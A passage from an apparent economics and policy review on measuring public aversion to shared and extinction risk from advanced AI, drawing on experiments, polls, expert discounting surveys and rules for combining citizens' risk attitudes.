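For health, aversion to shared risk was stronger than aversion to inequality, and slightly more people favoured unequal illness (46 percent) than opposed it (44 percent). For income, aversion to inequality was stronger, although in one test the difference was only marginally significant. The health answers imply that a shared risk is worse than the same risk borne separately, while the income answers imply that it is somewhat better. If the health result also held for death, a society that relied on a γ estimated from private gambles would be too willing to accept a risk of extinction.

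That condition may well not hold, because a few weeks of illness are very different from death. Abásolo and Tsuchiya also suggest that Spain's economic crisis may have made people unusually sensitive to income inequality, and they warn against using the size of the estimates. A respondent who is indifferent at three weeks has an implausible γ of about 24, because the losses are small compared with a whole year. Small losses produced equally implausible values in the studies of insurance.

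An older survey about risks to life suggests the opposite. In 1988, Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked university students about miners trapped in two separate mines. According to Abásolo and Tsuchiya, the students preferred a risk shared by all the miners to an option that would save some and not others. The students compared the two options directly, which may have drawn their attention to the inequality, whereas the Spanish respondents compared each option with a certain loss.

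### Choosing lotteries for other people

Rohde and Rohde ran an experiment with real money on 55 students in Rotterdam, nearly all of them economics students, in groups of eleven. Each student chose between ways of paying the other ten. At the end, the researchers picked one student and one of that student's choices and paid the group accordingly. The chooser always received 7.50 euros, which was also the average payment under every option, so self-interest could not affect the decision.

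In one set of choices, each of the ten people could have a separate even chance of receiving 10 or 5 euros, or a single lottery could give all ten the same amount. Alternatively, exactly five could receive 10 euros and the other five 5 euros, with the winners drawn by lot or chosen by student number. The table combines these choices with similar ones that used different odds and payments.

| Preferred option | Rejected option | Share of choices |
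|---|---|---|
| Separate lotteries | One shared lottery | 58% |
| One shared lottery | Fixed number of winners, drawn by lot | 61% |
| Separate lotteries | Fixed number of winners, drawn by lot | 73% |
| Winners drawn by lot | Winners selected by student number | 68% |

When Rohde and Rohde estimated the students' motives jointly, they found signs that the students liked collective risk, even though the students' preference for separate lotteries over a shared one looks like mild caution about it. They measured collective risk by the standard deviation of the group's total payment, which is 7.9 euros for ten separate lotteries and 25 euros for one shared lottery. According to their estimates, the students also liked unequal final payments, but disliked unequal chances and individual risk.

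The two findings are compatible because separate lotteries also lead to more unequal payments. In the estimated equation, the attraction of unequal payments outweighs the attraction of collective risk, and the equation predicts that 61 percent would choose separate lotteries over a shared one for 10 or 5 euros. The students' apparent taste for collective risk therefore doesn't mean that they preferred to let everyone win or lose together. The majority choices would also fit people who disliked both collective risk and unequal payments but liked individual risk, although the statistical estimates favour the reading that the students liked both.

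Rohde and Rohde offer responsibility aversion as a possible explanation. People who don't want to determine others' fates may prefer to leave more to chance. This could affect officials' decisions about AI if letting a project continue feels less like a choice than stopping it. But the experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the worst result for anyone was a payment of 4 euros.

These choices are also hard to apply to large populations. With ten people, separate lotteries can produce anything from no winners to ten. With 8 billion people who each face a separate 1 percent risk of death, the toll would almost always be within about 30,000 of 80 million, which is nearly the same as drawing exactly 80 million victims by lot. But the students ranked separate lotteries above the shared lottery and the draw below it, so their choices don't clearly show what they would prefer for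 humanity.

It may also matter whether the person choosing belongs to the group. Rohde and Rohde cite an experiment in which eight-year-old children preferred a shared lottery to separate ones, and an older study of risks of death in which people disagreed widely. In both studies, the people choosing were also affected by the result. The same is true of a leader who decides whether to build a dangerous AI, at least when the risk is extinction.

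### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked more directly whether people regard extinction as worse than the deaths it would involve. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead or from 80 percent dead to extinction. The researchers classed people who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

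The researchers tried several versions of the question with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and two versions with 196 Oxford students.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not humans | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
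| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The results suggest that people think first of the immediate victims. When the question directs their attention to the future, many more regard extinction as uniquely bad. The main result also held in the American and student samples, although the sterilisation version made no significant difference in the United States.

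A person can find extinction much worse than the number of deaths implies and still fail this test. The last step, to extinction, adds only a quarter as many deaths as the step before it. Someone who thinks it is three quarters as bad gives it three times as much weight as the deaths alone would, but the researchers would still classify that person as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The test therefore identifies people who hold an extreme form of the view, but it cannot show that everyone else gives extinction no extra weight.

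In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) followed up with surveys in the United States and China. About two thirds of participants in each country said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, compared with 78 percent in an American survey by Schubert and colleagues. The new surveys did not repeat the comparison with a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, so they don't show whether that result still holds.

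People's judgements about chances and priorities fit together poorly. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent but thought it would have to be 30 percent to become society's highest priority. In China the figures were 15 and 40 percent. In an experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median chance they required for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it did not change how they ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and homelessness. An estimate of catastrophe aversion would therefore depend on whether the analyst used the required chances or the rankings.

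### Why evolution may favour caution about shared risks

The economist Arthur Robson, later with Larry Samuelson, looked for the origins of such attitudes in natural selection. Suppose each member of a lineage has an even chance of leaving one surviving offspring or three. If each member's luck is independent, a large lineage doubles every generation and is about a million times as large after twenty. If all members share the same luck in each generation, and ten of the twenty generations are good, the lineage grows by a factor of only 3^10, or about 59,000, even though the average number of offspring is still two. A shared event that leaves no member with offspring ends the lineage, however large it has grown.

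Selection should therefore favour individuals who are more cautious about shared risks than about separate ones. This does not always hold, however. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, find conditions under which shared risk to fertility at young ages makes a population grow faster. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* treats sudden disasters separately from shared changes in birth and death rates, so an attitude that evolved in response to bad harvests may not suit a catastrophe.

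Selection may also favour variety in risk aversion. In the model in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021), a population grows fastest in the long run when its members differ in their aversion to shared risk. An even spread of γ between 0 and 2 comes close to the best mix. Some members can then take a shared gamble while more cautious members avoid it, which protects the population as a whole. An AI that could kill everyone would remove this protection, because cautious people would die along with those who took the gamble.

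These models explain why people might be especially wary of shared risks, but they do not show that governments should be, because maximising the number of descendants is not a good goal for policy. The argument is stronger for people who care whether humanity survives, since they have a separate reason to distinguish risks that leave survivors from risks that do not.

### Family lines and impatience

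In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) apply this reasoning to the discount rate. In their model, a person faces a yearly risk of dying individually and a further yearly risk of dying with everyone else. If the risks are 2 percent and 0.1 percent, someone who cares only about themselves discounts next year's well-being by about 2.1 percent and has no reason to distinguish the two causes of death. Someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a family of constant size, discounts it by only 0.1 percent, because births make up for individual deaths but cannot make up for extinction.

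The paradox in the title is that a greater perceived risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. If population and well-being stay constant, the expected future lasts 1,000 years at a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent and 100 years at 1 percent. Surviving one additional danger is therefore worth a tenth as much in the riskier world. But halving the yearly risk would double the expected future in either world. Growiec and Prettner accept that people might support a measure they believed would lower the risk. The paradox is therefore weakest for measures that lower the yearly risk, which matter most, provided that people trust them to work.

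### A planner's γ and a leader's γ

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner deciding whether to develop an AI that would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year but might kill everyone immediately. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest risk the planner would accept is 45 percent if γ is 1, but only 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2.

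The last figure is thousands of times smaller than the risks Jones found acceptable at γ = 2, mainly because of how the model values being alive. The model's results correspond to a present level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing, so at γ = 2 people already have nearly all the utility they could ever have. With Jones's value of life, the same equations would give an acceptable risk of about 8 percent.

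The planner has no special aversion to collective risk, and adding one requires a separate term. Growiec and Prettner recognise that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, and propose to allow for this by raising the discount rate. But a higher discount rate can increase the risk the planner accepts. At γ = 1.5, raising the rate from 0.2 to 3 percent increases the acceptable risk from 0.08 to 0.28 percent, because a society that discounts the future more heavily loses less if it goes extinct.

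Growiec and Prettner also expect political leaders and the heads of AI companies, rather than the public, to decide the matter, and suspect that these people are exceptionally willing to accept existential risk. By their account, several company leaders have put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25 percent and continued development. In the model, a planner with γ = 1 would accept such a risk, but one with γ = 1.5 would refuse it.

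This is an inference from leaders' careers and public statements, not a measurement of their preferences. As Growiec and Prettner acknowledge, leaders may also continue because they expect a less careful rival to build the system if they stop. Either way, a survey of the public's γ would not predict what leaders will do.

### What a private γ leaves out

One way to add the missing term is to count extinction as k times as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. In Jones's first model, using the AI for another year is then worthwhile if δ · k · v(c) ≤ g. At a growth rate of 10 percent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, k = 1.5 shortens the best period of use from 40 years to less than seven at γ = 1. If k is above 1.67, society should never start, whatever γ is.

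The answers to Parfit's question give a rough idea of people's values of k. Suppose someone thinks that a catastrophe killing 80 percent of humanity is 80 percent as bad as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. If they also find extinction uniquely bad, their k must be above 1.6, close to the point at which Jones's AI is not worth starting. About a quarter of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad when given no further information, and about three quarters did when told that the future would be extremely good. However, they were comparing outcomes, and might judge small probabilities of those outcomes differently.

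A γ measured with private lotteries can still help researchers estimate how much people would gain from higher incomes if AI went well. But researchers cannot infer k from it, because a person's choice of job or insurance policy does not affect whether humanity survives.

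## What opinion surveys about advanced AI do and do not measure

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but this does not measure how averse they are to risk. One person may want a slower pace because she would refuse even a small chance of catastrophe, while another may accept a fairly large chance but believe the danger is larger still. To estimate γ from their opinions, researchers would also need to know what each person believes about the danger, the gains, who will receive them, and what a slower pace would achieve.

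### What people say about pace, danger and benefit

In a September 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent called the speed of AI development "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In another poll that month, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

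A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank known for an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, had commissioned a survey about more advanced systems. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of adults opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until there is proof that it is safe and that people can control it. The same share supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. It is hard to say whether these results contradict the CBS result, because a pause "until proven safe" could last six months or forever.

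Respondents first read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. The text mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", according to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. Respondents then rated reasons for and against development. About two thirds considered abundance a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and a similar share considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. Only 58 percent considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, although Bostrom's case for an early launch rests mainly on longer lives. These ratings show which considerations people recognise, but not how much of one they would give up for another.

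The share of Americans who favour fast development is uncertain even within this survey. The Future of Life Institute puts it at 5 percent, counting only people who want development "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette's tables also include people who would leave development to normal business processes, which brings the share to 16 or 17 percent, depending on the type of AI. The firm's summary puts the same group at just under one in ten.

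Days later, in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans about AI in general, giving examples such as self-driving cars and film recommendations. About 49 percent of respondents thought AI mostly or very risky for society, but only 24 percent thought it that risky for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so many of them probably had other harms in mind, such as lost jobs. About a quarter expected large benefits, whether for society or for themselves.

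Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The share who are more concerned has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since 2023, even though AI has improved greatly, so it may reflect a general mood more than an estimate of danger. Opinions also vary by subject. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 12 percent expected a positive effect on jobs. The centre's researchers interviewed most respondents twice, about four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64 between their two answers about AI's overall effect on the country. Opinions are therefore fairly stable, though a single answer contains a good deal of noise.

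Few people who believe in an extreme danger treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll for the magazine *The Argument* in which 27 percent of voters said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and most of those did not consider extinction likely. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found a similar pattern when they tested messages on 1,063 people to learn how to mobilise the public. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and those about existential risk had the least.

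Concern about AI looks far stronger when survey questions don't mention trade-offs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that in 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they could agree without ranking other problems lower. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. If the switch has no drawbacks, even someone who is indifferent to risk has a reason to want it.

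In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI experts for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The voters considered AI's dangers more likely and more serious than the experts did, and favoured slower AI development. The team emailed 8,000 experts to recruit the 120, so those who took part may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI.

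| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents (United States) | Who commissioned or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | Adults | Associated Press and NORC |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Adults | Pew Research Center |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute |
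| Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | *The Argument* |
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | 2,519 adults | University of Wisconsin–Madison, with money from three foundations and institutes |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | October 2023 | 400 voters, plus 120 experts from several countries | Transformative Futures Institute, a nonprofit |

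The sponsors' interests do not seem to explain the broad support for regulating AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. In the university-sponsored Annenberg survey, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Support for an outright ban is weaker, with only 30 percent of the institute's respondents saying that superhuman AI should never exist.

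### What people say about sharing the gains

These surveys contain much less about how to divide the wealth that AI might create. Jain reports that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused some of the widespread problems they fear. The magazine's editor-in-chief, Jerusalem Demsas, points out that a basic income could mean $15,000 or $50,000 a person, and that people have not thought through the implications. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 63 percent considered a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, but this result does not show how much total income people would give up to avoid that concentration.

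To estimate inequality aversion, a pollster would have to specify who pays, who receives the money and how much is lost in the transfer. Suppose the owners of AI companies have ten times the income of the recipients. Someone with an inequality aversion of γ = 1 would support the transfer if at least 10 cents of each dollar arrived, while someone with γ = 0.5 would require at least 32 cents. Both might tell a pollster that they favour a basic income, so the pollster could not estimate γ from that answer.

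The evidence on sharing between countries is more indirect. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation of AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. But people may want common safety rules without wanting to share money between countries.

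### Why a wish for slower AI does not reveal γ

Suppose an AI would either raise everyone's consumption tenfold or kill everyone. As in Jones's calibration, a year of life today has a utility of 6 and extinction has a utility of 0. If p is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − p) · u(10) ≥ 6.

The highest acceptable chance is therefore 1 − 6/u(10). Tenfold consumption has a utility of 8.3 at γ = 1, 6.9 at γ = 2 and about 6.5 at γ = 3, so the limits are about 28, 13 and 8 percent. The table also shows the limits for smaller and larger gains.

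| Rise in consumption if AI goes well | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 times | 43.4% | 14.2% | 7.7% |

Someone with γ = 1 who puts the danger at 30 percent would refuse the tenfold rise, and so would someone with γ = 3 who puts it at 10 percent. A pollster who asked only whether to go ahead would record the same answer from both. The first person would accept the gamble for a hundredfold rise, so her answer also depends on how large a rise she expects from AI.

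If 64 percent of a country's people refused the gamble, it might be that everyone has γ = 1 and 64 percent put the danger above 28 percent, or that everyone puts the danger at 10 percent and 64 percent have a γ above about 2.4. The difference would matter to a government with new evidence about safety. If researchers showed convincingly that the danger was only 5 percent, everyone would accept the gamble in the first case, but people with a γ above about 4.2 would still refuse in the second.

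A preference for going slower also depends on what people think the extra time would achieve. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live, gives every year equal weight and puts today's danger at 10 percent. At γ = 2, she would rather launch the AI now than never, but she would prefer to wait ten years if safety research could reduce the danger to less than 9 percent in that time. At γ = 1, waiting would be worthwhile only if the danger fell to about 4 percent. Someone who calls the present pace "too fast" may therefore be willing to launch the AI eventually, and may just be optimistic about safety research.

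There is some evidence that both beliefs about AI and attitudes to risk affect people's views on its development. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety over innovation among people who considered AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and each extra point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement that AI development should continue. But people who enjoy risk may also think AI is safer, and cautious people may overestimate its danger, so neither correlation separates the effect of beliefs from that of risk attitudes.

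In Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk at γ = 2 because extra consumption benefits them more. But in a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people with lower incomes were substantially more worried about AI's negative effects. They suggest that disadvantaged people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. If so, disadvantaged people may expect to gain little or nothing from AI. Someone who expects no gain should refuse any risk, whatever their γ, so the survey does not show that poorer people are more averse to risk.

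Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closer to separating likelihood from impact by asking respondents to rate each danger on a separate scale for each. Both voters and experts thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more harmful. The impact scale ended at "catastrophic", so a respondent who gave the collapse of civilisation the top score could not rate extinction as worse. Voters also gave higher ratings than experts on both scales, so it is unclear how much of their preference for a slower pace came from perceived likelihood and how much from perceived impact.

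### An experiment that could separate beliefs from attitudes

In a choice experiment, researchers would specify how dangerous the AI is. Each respondent would read several scenarios and decide in each whether humanity should launch the AI or do without it and keep its present income. A computer would draw each feature of a scenario at random, independently of the others.

| Feature | Possible values |
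|---|---|
| Chance that the AI kills everyone | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent |
| Average income if it does not | 2, 10 or 100 times today's |
| Who receives the rise | Everyone in the world; everyone in the respondent's country; the richest tenth of each country |
| Launch date | Now, in 10 years or in 30 years |

These values produce 162 scenarios. If 2,000 people each judged eight of them, the researchers would have 16,000 choices, including about 2,700 for each level of danger. Because the researchers assign the stated danger at random, it is unrelated to what respondents believe about real AI. If far fewer people accept a 10 percent danger than a 5 percent one, the figures in the scenarios must have caused the difference.

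Researchers have to vary the size of the benefit because the highest risk a person would accept for a single benefit does not determine γ. Suppose two people would each accept at most a 13 percent risk for a tenfold rise in consumption. The first has γ = 2 and values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, while the second has γ = 1 and values it at about 15. For a hundredfold rise, the first would accept at most 14 percent and the second 23 percent, so researchers can tell them apart by asking about both rises.

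Her answers would still not show whether the second person puts a high value on her own life or considers extinction especially bad. She would give the same answers if she valued a year of life at 6 but thought extinction was 2.6 times as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. The survey should therefore give a random half of the respondents a private version, in which only one person receives the higher income and bears the risk of death. If people accept more risk for one person than for humanity, they probably have a special aversion to extinction.

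Surveys need similar care in describing who gains. If half the population becomes 19 times as rich and the other half gains nothing, average income still rises tenfold. But for someone who does not know which half she will be in, the highest acceptable risk falls from 28 to 20 percent at γ = 1, and from 13 to 7 percent at γ = 2. This drop may reflect only her fear of being in the half that gains nothing. Researchers should therefore tell each respondent what her own household would earn. If she accepts less risk in the more unequal of two scenarios where her household earns the same, she cares about other people or about equality.

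In a separate part of the survey, respondents would estimate the actual danger at the present pace, the danger after a ten-year delay, the likely rise in income and who would benefit. Half would answer these questions before the scenarios and half afterwards, so the researchers could check whether one part influences the other. The researchers should not copy the sliders of Gruetzemacher and colleagues exactly, because those started at zero, which may have lowered some answers.

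Researchers could use both sets of answers to predict whether each person should want slower development, given their own beliefs. If many people wanted slower development contrary to the prediction, they would probably have reasons outside the model, such as distrust of AI companies or the feeling that nobody had asked for their consent.

No published study appears to have varied the probability of an AI catastrophe independently of the benefits. The closest is Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. Respondents chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation.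 The gap was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. Researchers cannot calculate γ from these choices because the experiment did not vary how much danger a proposal would prevent or how much innovation it would sacrifice.

Researchers are running experiments with more concrete trade-offs on less dramatic subjects. *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (An and Zhu, 2026) registers a plan to present people with different safety outcomes and data collection practices for AI traffic management. Respondents rate the importance of several policy goals before and after they see the trade-offs. Collecting ratings before and after would also be useful in an experiment on extinction, because many people might be considering the trade-off for the first time and change their priorities as they answer.

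### When respondents do not accept the scenario

The method depends on people answering as if the stated danger were true, and many may not. Suppose a woman with γ = 1 believes that advanced AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. When a survey puts the danger at 10 percent, she answers as if it were 30 percent, halfway between the two figures. Averaging in the same way, she would accept a tenfold rise only at stated dangers of up to about 5 percent. Researchers who assumed she believed the stated figures would conclude that her γ was 3.9.

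A man with γ = 3 who dismisses the danger might mentally halve every figure he reads. He would then accept stated dangers of up to 15 percent, and his γ would appear to be 1.8, so the experiment would rank the two people in the wrong order. The experiment is meant to separate beliefs about the danger from aversion to risk, but it would make people who fear AI look more averse to risk than they are and people who dismiss the danger look less averse than they are.

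Researchers can reduce the problem of respondents doubting the stated risk by asking them afterwards what chance they had in mind and using that figure in the analysis. They could also set the choice in a fictional world whose scientists have already measured the danger. This would make the stated risk easier to accept, but respondents might then treat the decision as a game.

Other people may reject the choice altogether. In Eom and colleagues' survey, just over a quarter of Americans at least somewhat agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits. Some of them would presumably refuse every scenario, even those with no danger, and the formula would give them an infinite γ. At the other extreme, 36 percent agreed that not creating AI would be irresponsible, and some of them might accept every scenario.

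If a quarter of respondents refused every scenario, including them would raise the estimate of γ considerably, because the median respondent would then be more averse to risk than two thirds of the people who were willing to make trade-offs. Leaving the refusers out would produce a γ for only three quarters of the public. Scenarios with zero danger can help explain the refusals, because anyone who rejects a tenfold rise in income at no risk either does not believe the risk is zero or objects to something else. Researchers should report the share of such people separately, to avoid treating an objection unrelated to risk as a high γ.

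## Whose answers count and how they are combined

Even a well-designed choice experiment would produce thousands of different values of γ. To make a single decision about AI, a government would need a rule for combining them and a reason for asking some people and not others. It would also have to justify using people's answers at all. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether governments should do this when setting discount rates.

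### Citizens' preferences or ethical argument

William Nordhaus took the descriptive position that ρ and γ should fit how people actually save and invest. Frank Ramsey, Nicholas Stern and the philosopher John Broome treat them as ethical judgements, which need a moral defence whatever people do. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) put the long-term discount rate in Nordhaus's 2008 work at 4.5 percent and Stern's central rate at 1.4 percent.

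The best argument for the descriptive position is that a democratic government acts for its citizens and spends their money, so it should not replace their priorities with an adviser's moral theory. Nordhaus accused his opponents of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". He also made an economic argument. Suppose a project costs 100 dollars and pays 250 dollars in fifty years. It passes at Stern's rate, but 100 dollars invested at 4.5 percent would grow to about 900 dollars by then, and the people alive at that time would presumably prefer the 900.

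Future people would get the money only if somebody left it invested for fifty years and then handed it over. The economic argument also assumes that someone will be alive to receive it. The argument is a good reason to compare different ways of helping future people, but it is little help in deciding whether to accept a risk of extinction, because a fund cannot compensate people who have died.

Those who favour ethical argument point out that how people treat their own money does not settle what they owe to others. A woman who borrows at 20 percent to pay for a holiday is impatient about her own life, but she has not said that her grandchildren's suffering matters less than hers. An ethicist accused of arrogance can reply that proposing a value of ρ does not impose it, since voters can still reject the argument.

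Surveys fall between the two positions. They fit the democratic argument better than interest rates do, because richer people have more influence in a market, while a survey can count everyone equally. Researchers can also ask what a government should do for others, which can't be inferred from how people save. But a respondent may have thought about the question for only two minutes, in which case the ethicists' complaint about unexamined preferences applies to her answer too.

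### What economists and philosophers recommend

Governments have mostly asked experts. Drupp and colleagues identified 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals and in 2014 received replies from 197, 185 of whom gave numbers. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. They found 46 with relevant publications, and 29 replied. Only 15 gave any numbers, and between 10 and 14 answered each question.

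| Recommendation | Economists, median | Economists, mean | Economists, range | Philosophers, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% | 2.4% |
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% | 0.075% |
| γ | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 | 1.25 |
| Weight on ethical rather than descriptive considerations | 70% | 62% | 0 to 100% | 80% |

Few of the economists sided fully with either camp. About 30 percent recommended Stern's rate or a lower one, 9 percent recommended Nordhaus's or a higher one, and 80 percent thought ethical and descriptive considerations both mattered. The researchers also asked each expert for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. A rate of 2 percent fell within that range for 77 percent of the economists and for all but one of the philosophers who answered.

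The economists and philosophers agree on a rate of about 2 percent but disagree about values. The philosophers chose a lower ρ and their median γ was higher, although with so few answers the difference in γ could easily be due to chance. At the economists' median growth forecast of 1.6 percent, the Ramsey rule gives about 2.1 percent for both groups: 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 with the economists' medians and 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.6 with the philosophers'. At that rate, a benefit of 100 dollars in fifty years is worth about 35 dollars today.

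If AI raised growth to 10 percent, the economists and philosophers would no longer agree. The median economist's discount rate would be 10.5 percent and the median philosopher's 12.6 percent, so the same benefit would be worth 52 cents to the economist and 19 cents to the philosopher. A government therefore could not safely apply the experts' consensus on climate policy to a future with much faster growth.

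The experts' γ is an even weaker guide to gambles on AI. The questionnaire presented it as a component of a discount rate, so most respondents were probably thinking about growth over time, not risk. Many also seem not to have used it, since only 36 economists recommended the rate implied by their own ρ, γ and growth forecast. On average the formula gave 3.5 percent, more than a percentage point above the rate respondents recommended. In their comments, respondents cited uncertainty about growth and the increasing scarcity of natural goods as reasons for going lower.

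### Whether experts have standing on values

Drupp and colleagues defend consulting experts, arguing that they have spent far more time on the problem than the public has and that governments already rely on experts to set interest rates. Nesje and colleagues reply that economists have no special expertise in ethics, so philosophers should be consulted too. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that an expert's values should count for more than anyone else's.

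Experts clearly have special authority on forecasts of growth or of the danger from AI, because those forecasts will eventually prove right or wrong. They can also explain what a value of γ implies. Someone who favours γ = 5 may change her mind on learning that, in Okun's leaky bucket, it means accepting the loss of up to 97 percent of the money taken from one person to help another with half the income. But once everyone understands the implications, experts have no more right than anyone else to decide how much danger everyone should face.

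Economists based in Europe recommended an average rate of 1.9 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for those elsewhere, even though the researchers had asked everyone for a single global figure. Of the economists whose details the researchers could find, 167 were men and 16 were women, and only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. If the answers partly reflect where experts live, a panel with different members would give different advice.

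Some philosophers objected to the exercise itself. One wrote that nobody can split the weight between ethical and descriptive considerations, because the ethical question can only be answered once the facts are known. Another thought it acceptable to care more about people who are closer to us, which would justify a positive ρ that falls to zero over a few generations. A table of medians cannot show either view, so officials who consult experts on AI would probably learn more from the experts' reasons than from their numerical answers.

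### Combining different attitudes to one risk

Suppose a society consists of three equal groups with γ = 1, 2 and 3. In Jones's calibration (see the previous section), they would accept extinction risks of up to about 28, 13 and 8 percent, respectively, for a tenfold rise in consumption. The table shows the highest risk society would accept under each of six rules. The last column replaces the most cautious group with one that has γ = 10 and would accept a risk of up to about 2 percent.

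| Rule | γ = 1, 2 and 3 | γ = 1, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three limits | 16% | 14% |
| Average γ, then calculate the limit | 13% | 5% |
| Add up everyone's expected utility | 17% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 13% | 13% |
| Unanimous consent | 8% | 2% |
| Any group may go ahead alone | 28% | 28% |

Averaging γ gives extreme answers a lot of influence because γ has no maximum. This is a problem with survey data, where a careless respondent can easily appear to have a γ of 50. Averaging the limits is safer because they can only lie between 0 and 100 percent, but it lets people gain influence by exaggerating. If the boldest group claimed that it would accept any risk at all, the average limit would rise from 16 to 40 percent.

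Adding up utilities gives the highest figure of the first five because the group with γ = 1 gains most from the extra wealth. This rule requires the planner to compare the groups' gains in well-being. Jones's calibration makes the comparison possible by assuming that a year of life is worth six years of consumption to everybody, which no vote or survey has tested.

Under majority voting, the median voter decides. At a danger of 10 percent, the groups with γ = 1 and γ = 2 vote to go ahead, and at 15 percent only the group with γ = 1 does, so the outcome changes at the median limit of 13 percent. Voters gain nothing by exaggerating, because a bold voter who pretends to be bolder still casts one vote in favour. At a danger of 12 percent, the third of the population with γ = 3 would face a risk it had rejected. A larger share of the gains could not win this group over, because even unlimited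 consumption would justify a risk of only 7.7 percent for its members.

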